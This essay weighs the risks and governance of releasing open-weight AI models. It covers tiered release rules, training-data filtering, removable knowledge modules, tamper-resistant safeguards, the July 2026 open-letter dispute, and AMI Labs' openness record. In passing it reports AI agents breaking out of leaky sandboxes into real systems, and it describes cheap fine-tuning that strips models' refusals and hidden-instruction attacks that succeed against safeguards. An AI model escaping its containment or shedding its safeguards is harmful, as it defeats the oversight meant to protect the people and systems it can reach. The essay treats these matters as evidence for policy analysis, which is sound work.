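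Attackers seem to have the advantage in computer security for now. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. The most likely reason is that defenders need it to be more reliable. A criminal whose agent fails can try again, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server suffers the same kind of harm an attack would cause. Zhang adds the old problem that defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one.

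Defenders have some advantages too. Today's attack agents are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before criminals do, although each fix protects only the organisations that install it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in November that the volunteers and companies who maintain the core of Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

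AISI sees another benefit for defenders in the lag of open models behind closed ones, which it put at four to seven months for cyber skills. Companies with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix their own weaknesses. This points to a conflict in LeCun's argument, because a shorter lag makes open platforms a better remedy in step 4 but gives defenders less time to prepare in step 5.

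Amodei thinks the balance in biology could be much worse. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. Equal access to a model does not make the two sides equal here, because the defender still has to run trials, build factories and persuade people to be vaccinated.

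Amodei's argument depends on a model that could do this, and nobody has shown publicly that one exists. He says that testing should decide the question. But the difference in speed doesn't depend on how good today's models are, and the open letter's claim that open tools favour the defender has little support in biology. The claim is more plausible for software, where a defender can write a fix in hours and send it to millions of machines.

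### LeCun's replies to the critics

LeCun argues that language models rarely go beyond what a library holds. He told Fridman in 2024 that building a biological weapon is much harder than getting instructions for one. He also said that even countries don't use such weapons, because they can't protect their own people from them.

The point about building is sound, and Kapoor and colleagues also question whether information is the main obstacle. The comparison with a library is weaker now, because a model can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a textbook can't do. The troubleshooting test measured roughly this ability. Some groups also lack a government's restraint. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed largely for technical reasons. If poor technique stops such groups, a model that improves it removes a real defence.

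LeCun has also compared AI with the printing press. Books made people better informed, and he thinks this was worth the upheaval that followed, including long religious wars in Europe. He points to the Ottoman Empire, which restricted printing, as a warning to governments that want to restrict AI.

The comparison to the printing press is strong on who controls information. A ruler who licensed every press could decide what his subjects read, and a firm that controls the main AI assistants might gain some of that power. The comparison also fits the critics' point that a released model can't be recalled, since printed books couldn't be recalled either.

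Comparing an open model to a book is misleading once the model can act. A reader needs skill and patience to use what a book teaches, but a model connected to the right software can do the work itself. One person can also run a thousand copies of a model at once, without needing a thousand skilled people. One of AISI's tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so this result overstates what the model could do against a well-guarded company.

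LeCun uses spam as an example of defences keeping up with attackers. Anyone can send junk email, but most people see little of it because filters use the same kind of technology as the senders. He expects people's own AI systems to protect them from malicious ones in much the same way.

Spam filters work because their mistakes usually do little harm. A filter that stops 99.9 percent of a million junk messages lets through a thousand, which annoys some people. But if one of those messages gives a criminal free access to a hospital's network, the filter has failed. Nothing comparable to a filter exists for a pandemic, and the first mistake would do its damage before anyone could learn from it. Spam filtering also complicates the case for spreading power widely, since much of the best filtering depends on a few big email companies that can see patterns across billions of messages.

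In October 2026, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems, including the one at Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

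Better containment probably would have prevented those incidents. But while a closed developer can fix its own sandbox, everyone who runs an open model has to build one. Criminals won't try to contain their models, and the thousands of other people who download the weights are unlikely to succeed if the richest laboratories can't.

### How small added risks build up

An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. Well before K3.1 Pro appeared, an article on the national-security site Lawfare described freely available open models as extremely useful for organising various hacking tasks. A developer could cite those models to argue that its own release adds little risk, and the next developer could then cite that release as well.

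Let *R*ᵢ be the total risk after release number *i*. The added risks of *n* releases sum to

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀

Small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one. Suppose developers agree not to release any model that raises the risk by more than 5 percent over the last one, and every model raises it by 3 percent. Every model would pass, but the risk would be 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34 times its original level, after ten releases and 1.81 times after twenty.

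Reflection's trial shows how this could happen. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, which is a sensible way to find out what Beam adds for someone who already has K3. But if each later company compares its model only with the one before it, nobody will measure the total increase in dangerous capabilities.

The opposite mistake is to compare each new model with a world that has no AI. Evaluators who do this attribute to the model dangers that would remain if its developer kept it closed. They could avoid both mistakes by reporting the risk relative to the latest available models and relative to what was available on a fixed date, although Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish.

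A released model also stays available, so a small yearly risk adds up over time. If a model creates a 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

This assumes the yearly chance stays the same. Better vaccines or more secure software would lower it, and many old attack techniques stop working as people fix the flaws behind them. The total can therefore fall between releases, but only if defences improve faster than the models.

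### How closed models spread capabilities too

Closed models don't fully contain dangerous capabilities, which reduces the marginal risk of open release. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Copies soon circulated freely, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the case to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model, and the developer may never find out.

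Capabilities can also spread when no weights leak. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so a closed model can help produce an open rival. Amodei says Chinese companies have done this on an industrial scale with American models, and that it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier.

Other attackers use closed models directly. The resellers that the NCSC mentions can help them get around bans and identity checks. Safeguards can also fail. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers who planted hidden instructions for a model still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts.

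Suppose 100 people want to misuse a closed model, and the developer stops 60 of them. Releasing an equally capable open model would help only those 60. If illegal resellers already serve 30 of them, release helps only the other 30. Critics who compare open release with perfect control overestimate the effect of release. Supporters who point out that controls on closed models fail sometimes overlook the people the developer does stop.

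Anthropic said in 2026 that it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models for activity that could support the development of biological weapons (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). This shows that closed models attract dangerous users and that a developer can catch some of them. If those users had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no way of knowing.

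Keeping a model closed mostly delays the spread of its capabilities. Five months after the US government's June order to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5, Moonshot let anyone download the comparable K3.1 Pro. A company with neglected security can find its forgotten keys and install missing updates in five months, but that is not enough time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

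## Deciding whether to release a model and under what rules

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so it has to check a model before releasing it. It also can't rely on safeguards built into the weights, because in published tests a capable misuser could undo even the most durable ones for less than $100 of computing. Most of the protection therefore comes from deciding when to release a model and to whom.

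### Testing the version a misuser would have

A developer should test at least three versions of a model: the one it plans to publish, a copy trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and a copy trained further on dangerous material and connected to search and other software. The third is closest to what a capable misuser would run. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that testing only the published version reveals little about modified copies, because altering a model is so cheap. They cite a team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

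Developers rarely report tests on altered copies of their models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They also note that people who invent safeguards often report that these withstand thousands of steps of such fine-tuning, while outside testers defeat them within several hundred. People with no stake in the safeguards' success should therefore do at least some of the testing.

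Outsiders could test a model between its launch and the release of its weights. British and American government testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability during the eleven days between the two, according to NIST. Shen reported their results on 24 July, three days before the weights came out. A developer could also give testers the weights during that period so that they could test altered copies. But Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had already announced the release date, and it would have had at most eleven days to change its plans after a bad result.

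### Choosing how widely to release it

Next, the developer uses the results to estimate the marginal risk of release. It then has four main options.

| Option | Suits a model that | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Adds little danger even after alteration | None over copies |
| Delayed release | Adds a danger that defenders can reduce within months, such as finding software flaws | All of it until the release date |
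| Access for vetted users | Adds a danger that would take years to counter, but has clear scientific uses | Identity checks and contracts, unless a copy leaks |
| No release | Could cause a catastrophe even in a few hands | All of it, unless somebody steals the weights |

A delay costs something, because people go without the model. Let *b* be the benefit lost each month, *m* the number of months, *q* the chance that the model is seriously dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, and *r* the chance that the extra time reveals the danger. Waiting is worthwhile if

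*r* × *q* × *L* > *m* × *b*

In a hypothetical case, releasing a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a £1 billion loss, and waiting gives an even chance of spotting the danger in time. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of £5 million. If the release would bring benefits of £2 million a month, a delay of up to two and a half months is worthwhile. A small chance of serious harm can thus justify a short wait when nobody can reverse the release. The wait is worth less if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model.

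*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests two forms of vetted access. Approved researchers could download the most capable models, much as approved scientists get records from medical databases such as UK Biobank, or they could work with a model in a sandbox without holding its weights. A sandbox is safer because downloaded weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did soon after approved researchers received them. But only a download protects a ministry or hospital from having its access cut off.

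The more technical compromises are a long way from practical use. A developer can keep part of a model on its own server and publish the rest, though Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can often reconstruct a small hidden part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

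Before a full release, the developer should prepare for mistakes it won't be able to correct. It can report the software flaws its model found, give the software's maintainers time to fix them, and warn companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps researchers recognise later copies and study where the model has spread, though it doesn't let anyone recall the copies.

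### Applying a tiered rule to a hypothetical model

Each developer currently sets its own limits. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, and DeepSeek published an update to its open-weight R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but the case shows that one company's caution can achieve little if another uses a different standard.

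Toh and Jain propose three tiers, which regulators or independent testing bodies would assign. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone could download its models. Tier 2 is for research and development, with some open weights and more identity checks as capability rises. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, whose weights would not be public. A model gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of four scales, and the highest score decides its tier:

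*T* = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

Suppose a group of universities trains a base model, Delta, for school assistants. It is a strong general model, but tests find no dangerous abilities near the frontier, so it scores 2 for capability. It can carry out plans of several steps while a person checks its progress, which also scores 2. Its subject matter and educational purpose each score 1. Delta's tier is max(2, 2, 1, 1) = 2, so the universities could probably publish it under a licence with some restrictions.

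Then somebody connects Delta to a program that lets it work for days without supervision. Its autonomy score rises to 3, which puts it in Tier 3, where model weights should stay private. Since anyone with the weights can make this change, a careful regulator would have to score Delta for the autonomy a user could give it. Most capable open models would be in Tier 3 if they were scored this way.

Two other rules could also restrict access. A model whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer shows otherwise. Toh and Jain also list "mass communication at scale" among the sensitive domains, and a base model for a whole country's assistants could fit that description. They want to keep educational models open, but a strict regulator could use their scheme to close many of the models LeCun's argument requires.

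The thresholds would determine how often this happens. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. These figures are easy to check before training starts, but they become less useful as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Toh and Jain would use tests of dangerous abilities to set the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. This makes more sense than a computing limit, though it gives a lot of power to whoever designs the tests.

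### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can remove text about dangerous subjects before training so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats, with a filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. Their model knew less about the subject and was much harder to retrain than models with safeguards added afterwards. But it could still answer questions when someone gave it a relevant textbook or paper, and a model connected to a search engine can find such papers by itself.

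Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the same idea on models that learn from proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data. In one test, they measured how much better the models predicted the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore limited mainly what the models learned about viral proteins, and it was more effective in larger models. The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins and restored almost all of the lost ability for about $80.

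The $80 covers only computing. An attacker also needs the right data and enough skill to use it, and these are probably the bigger obstacles for a novice. Neither would be difficult for a trained biologist with a public database of viral proteins.

Results on commercial models are less clear. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from gpt-oss's training data (Fortune, 2025), but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective. They think filtering works best on whole fields of science. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because the text that teaches a model to attack programs also teaches it to write and repair them.

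### Training modules that a developer can remove

Filtering produces one model that lacks a subject for everybody, including the vaccine researchers who need it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way around this called GRAM. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model reads a paper on virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the main part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module. The output of each layer is

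*h*ₒᵤₜ = *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *E*₁ is the main part, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it's off. A developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish what remains and keep the full model for vetted laboratories. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models.

In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. When half the training text had no labels, both kinds of model learned much of what the researchers meant to keep out, but GRAM models learned less of it. With the module removed, a GRAM model predicted text on the missing subject as well as an ordinary model would after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for a filtered model.

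These results come from small models. The largest had 5 billion parameters, and K3 has 560 times as many. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never use it. The developer would also decide who gets the missing modules, so a laboratory in Senegal might need permission from a company in California to study a virus with the model.

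### Building safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Other developers train a finished model to resist attempts to remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of which had defences of this sort. None kept its safeguards under every kind of tampering.

The table compares the three approaches.

| Approach | What it achieved | What it took to undo |
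|---|---|---|
| Filtering text | Less knowledge of biological threats in a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Up to 305 million tokens of further training, under $100 |
| Filtering viral proteins | Poorer predictions about viruses, with little effect on other proteins | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, $47 to $79 |
| Removable modules | About the same as filtering, in models of up to 5 billion parameters | Unknown, as the main tests used only about 0.5 million tokens |
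| Safeguards added after training | Refusals in the published version | At least one of nine kinds of tampering, for every model |

The attack on GRAM used about 1/600 as much text as the one that defeated the filtered language model, which is too little to show whether GRAM would last longer than filtering. For now, a developer should treat all these measures as obstacles for casual misusers and make its release decision as if a skilled misuser had already removed them.

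### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political fight. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, and four days later Axios published an account of the restrictions on Chinese open models that American officials had been considering. According to PPC Land, they included:

- putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations with which American companies can't trade freely without a licence
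- issuing an official warning about the laboratories
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- using powers meant to protect American supply chains.

Officials worried about harming innovation had blocked all of these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 strengthened the case for acting. The complaint was partly that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

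On 24 July a group of companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter Microsoft organised. Counts of its signatories differ because companies kept joining. PPC Land counted 77, including Google and OpenAI. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that those two signed only over the following weekend, so 77 can't be the first-day count. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 signatories by 2 August.

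The signatories argued that open weights let more people build on advanced AI, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that nobody can control a model after release or easily trace altered versions. But they thought it was more dangerous to rely on a few closed models, which they called "a small number of single points of failure". They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted laws against its abuse.

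Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out. He wrote that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would miss the people he worries about, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic asked instead for three measures:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
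3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones such as those from universities and start-ups.

The two sides were closer than the coverage suggested. Amodei accepted much of what the signatories wrote in the letter about access, competition and customers' control, and he shared their preference for targeted rules on distillation. The signatories' requests, as PPC Land lists them, leave room for safety tests. Tech Policy Press published an argument for a middle position, that banning open models is a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The two sides still disagreed mainly about whether openness makes AI safer on balance and how much a developer should have to prove before release.

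### Who gains from each position

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. PPC Land also repeats an anonymous claim that such labs or their allies propose a ban to the administration every three to five months. The claim doesn't name any company, so it is weak evidence against Anthropic in particular.

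On 22 November, LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and wanted to stay in control. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Amodei had not publicly answered the post by 25 November. In July, he had written that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but that this had never been his goal.

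Amodei has rejected a ban on open models in writing, so the record doesn't support the claim that he wants one. The tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's models too. OpenAI, where he worked until 2020, published GPT-2 in stages and released the whole model within nine months.

LeCun's case would be stronger without the word "illegal". Limits on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models and compete with Anthropic on price. Anthropic had also just sold $81 billion of shares to the public, so it had more investors to satisfy than in July. Amodei can sincerely believe in all three measures and still profit from them.

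The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out the computers that run models, Hugging Face hosts the model files, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that need cheap models. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, devoted his first post on X to the letter. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes a stricter chip rule in November as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang.

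A company's signature may not show what its own people think. OpenAI signed the letter even though Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones. The International Center for Law & Economics published a rebuttal of his view. Both sides have money at stake, so a reader learns more by asking which claims have been tested than by asking who profits.

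### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its rules. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems, whether or not the weights are public.

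The Swiss model Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its licence sets conditions for large hosting companies and so isn't free in the required sense. Project Tapestry could lose the exemption if it succeeds, since a 100-day run on BharatGen's chips alone would cross the threshold.

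The main American state laws regulate large developers and make little distinction between open and closed models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law forbids publishing weights, and a non-profit consortium would be exempt from the heaviest duties because its revenue is too small. The Trump administration has pressured states to drop their own AI rules, so these laws may not last in their present form.

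Congress has not passed a law requiring approval before a developer publishes weights. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation before deployment, and it counts open release as deployment. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that revived a federal safety review of models before release.

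American export controls barely apply to published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some powerful closed models, but it excluded weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed its licence requirement for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

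Closed models proved easier to stop than open ones. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

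Controls on chips can affect open models before anybody trains them. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip limits by renting computers abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it gives such companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Running for 100 days at 30 percent of their top speed, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of what Apertus needed. The rule could therefore slow the next Chinese open model, but it does not affect K3.

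The Chinese government could also restrict the supply. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July the government was apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. People outside China would keep the copies they have but might not get new models.

### Whether mandatory testing would concentrate control

Testing is the most promising of Anthropic's three measures for reducing misuse of open models, because it deals with the models directly. It could also help the biggest companies, which can afford lawyers and testing staff and would be hurt less than small developers by a long wait for approval. The cost of the tests is probably not decisive. A full set costing $5 million would take less than 5 percent of BharatGen's $112 million grant. An exemption for less capable models would spare most universities and start-ups,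 but not a consortium that tries to match the frontier, as Tapestry says it must.

A government that can block a model on safety grounds may also be tempted to block it for other reasons. The June restrictions show how suddenly officials can act. China already tests models for their political answers, and the American government has rules on ideological neutrality for the models it buys. A law on testing should therefore name the dangers it covers, such as help with biological weapons, and exclude models' political opinions.

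If a release test required safeguards to survive fine-tuning, no open model in the TamperBench study would pass, and the test would effectively ban capable open models. A fairer test would measure how much more harm people could do with an altered copy than they can already do without it. Closed models should have to pass the same test, with allowance for the controls their developers can enforce.

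Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and Özcan and colleagues expect some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. If so, most of the world would depend on whoever holds those models. Restricting models too early also has a downside. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China.

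Procedural rules could limit the testers' power. Public institutes in several countries could run the tests against published criteria, so that no government or company decides alone. They could test small developers' models for free and set a deadline for all tests, after which a developer may release its model unless the institutes have found a specific danger. A developer should also be able to appeal to a court. These rules would not bind a company in a country that refuses to take part, which is why Amodei thinks testing has to include China.

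## Judging AMI Labs' commitment to open research

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is a Paris company that LeCun founded in December 2025 to build world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, including in response to actions. Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

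LeCun asks other companies to open their models, so it is fair to judge his own company, AMI Labs, by what it releases. AMI has kept its word so far, mostly because it promised very little. By early December 2026, it had published one substantial paper with code that was clearly its own, and apparently no downloadable weights.

### What AMI has promised

On its website, AMI Labs says it wants to build the future of AI with industry and academic researchers "via open publications and open source". LeBrun has said the company will open "a lot of code", which VKTR describes as substantial portions of it. Neither statement covers all the weights or all the data, or gives a date. "A lot" sets no minimum, so a company could truthfully say it had opened a lot of code if it published its testing tools but kept its best model private.

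AMI also plans to license technology to industry. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, describes one track for open research and tools and another for "commercially licensable products". Nabla, the health company LeBrun used to run, secured preferential access to AMI's future technology in return for supporting his move. Such access is worth having only if others must wait or pay, so AMI presumably expects to keep some of its technology private, at least for a while.

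AMI Labs will find it harder to release its data than its code. According to the Wikipedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company plans to develop its models with firms in data-intensive industries. A manufacturer is unlikely to let AMI publish recordings of its production line, and it may object to the release of weights trained on them.

It isn't clear how soon these commercial interests will matter. The same entry puts a saleable product about five years away, but Becher quotes LeBrun as expecting the first usable technology in about a year.

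### Which papers are AMI's own

Much of AMI's research concerns the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a design for world models that LeCun has promoted since 2022. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, *z*. A predictor takes *z* and an action, and predicts the next list. To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal as *g* and searches for the *h* actions whose predicted result, *ẑ*ₕ, comes closest to it:

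minimise ‖*ẑ*ₕ − *g*‖²

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why this might work better than predicting video. Nobody can predict every pixel of the next frame, so the encoder should drop the unpredictable details and keep what matters for the prediction.

LeCun is also a professor at New York University (NYU), and several of his colleagues hold university posts, so his name on a paper doesn't make it an AMI release. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) describes a small JEPA that trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. LeCun co-wrote it but listed only NYU as his affiliation, and none of his co-authors listed AMI.

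Three more papers appeared in October. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacked several JEPAs so that the upper ones predict further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones. In a simulated maze, using three levels raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18 to 73 percent. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studied one way such models can fail. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the design for robot arms and humanoids.

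| Paper | Authors who list AMI | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0 of 5 | Code |
| H-JEPA | 5 of 5 | Code |
| Preserving Unstable Modes | 1 of 4 (LeCun) | Code |
| RoboJEPA | 0 of 12 | Code and all trained models |

French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) treats all three October papers as the work of AMI's team, but RoboJEPA is from Meta, with some authors at Canadian institutions. One of its senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI, which may explain the confusion. The article is right that H-JEPA marks a change, since most earlier papers by AMI's staff had ties to their former employers.

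Even H-JEPA is partly university work. Four of its five authors also list affiliations with NYU, Brown University or the French research institute INRIA. The lead author is a doctoral student at NYU who became an intern at AMI in May, and doctoral students need to publish regardless of their employer's policy. A paper by AMI's permanent staff alone, about a model the company hopes to sell, would be much better evidence of how open AMI is with its research.

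### The record against a checklist

| Item | What AMI has promised | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | "Open publications" | H-JEPA, and a share in work led by universities |
| Code | "A lot" | Released for H-JEPA |
| Weights | Nothing specific | No release announced on its site or on H-JEPA's title page |
| Data | Nothing specific | H-JEPA used simulations and DROID, a public collection of robot recordings |
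| Licence | "Open source", with no licence named | No company-wide policy on its site |
| Delay before release | No limit | None between H-JEPA's paper and its code, which came out on the same day |
| Strongest models | Nothing specific | Unknown, as AMI hasn't said what its strongest model is |

The missing weights matter little because LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, so anyone with its code and a decent graphics chip can train a copy overnight. H-JEPA's bottom level is the same small model. By November, *WARP-JEPA* (2026) had built on H-JEPA with a faster planner. Instead of running 30 to 90 rounds of optimisation, the planner proposes several plans and picks the best in a single pass. This suggests that a paper and code are enough for other researchers to work with, though the evidence is weaker if the WARP-JEPA team has ties to AMI.

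Releasing weights becomes more important as models grow. Zholus and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that only those trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations could solve certain simulated tasks involving moving objects. An H100 chip running at 30 percent of its top speed would need about 13 months for that many operations. A university with a hundred of these chips could finish in four days. But if AMI's commercial models need a thousand times as much computation, the same university would need more than ten years, and the code would be of little use to it without the weights.

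Meta therefore did better than AMI on this checklist in October. It released every trained RoboJEPA model, along with the code for training the models and running them on robots. The training data came from 23 public datasets. AMI is a young company and may catch up, but the most complete of the four releases came from Meta, which LeCun left partly because of talk there of restricting publications.

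### What open publication has achieved so far

The paper by Toso and colleagues shows why AMI's customers should want the company to publish. During training, a JEPA can make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same list of numbers. H-JEPA and LeWorldModel prevent this with a method called SIGReg, which keeps the lists spread out. Toso and colleagues proved that a model can score perfectly on both prediction and SIGReg and still leave out the information a controller needs.

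Suppose a robot has two kinds of wobble. One halves at every step, and the other grows by 10 percent. An encoder that records only the shrinking wobble can predict it perfectly, and its numbers can be as well spread out as SIGReg requires. Meanwhile the other wobble, starting at 0.01, reaches

0.01 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 138

after 100 steps if nothing corrects it. A real robot would have fallen over long before then, while its controller saw nothing wrong.

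Toso and colleagues propose fixing this by making the model also infer which actions led from the first image to the last, so that it can't leave out anything those actions affect. This worked on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, where the standard method failed. AMI describes its systems as "controllable and safe", so a hospital or a factory has good reason to want such flaws published before it buys one. LeCun deserves some credit for co-authoring a paper about a weakness in a method he helped invent.

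Zhang and colleagues also reported that adding a third level to H-JEPA made it much worse at pushing a block into position. The recordings of that task were probably too short to provide enough training data. Companies tend to leave such failures out of product announcements.

### Secrecy about products and about research

In September 2026, TechCrunch published an article headlined "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets". French Tech Journal's list of AMI news includes what appears to be an extract, in which the writer describes sharing a panel with AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat and pressing him on what the company was working on. The headline suggests that he revealed little.

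AMI can keep its products secret without breaking its promise of open research. A company can publish a planning method and still refuse to say which carmaker is testing it. Rabbat was guarded about AMI's plans in the article, but within weeks he published some of its research as an author of H-JEPA.

AMI doesn't seem to have claimed a scientific result while withholding what others need to check it. It would be keeping research secret if, for example, it announced that a new model could run a chemical plant more safely than human operators but published no method, test or code. It has made few public claims of any kind, and in June 2026 its updates page still had only one entry, AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026).

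AMI's commitment to open research will be harder to judge once it has customers. Its researchers could publish a method tested on public robot videos while the company keeps private a much better version trained on a client's data. Outsiders could read the papers without learning what AMI's technology can do.

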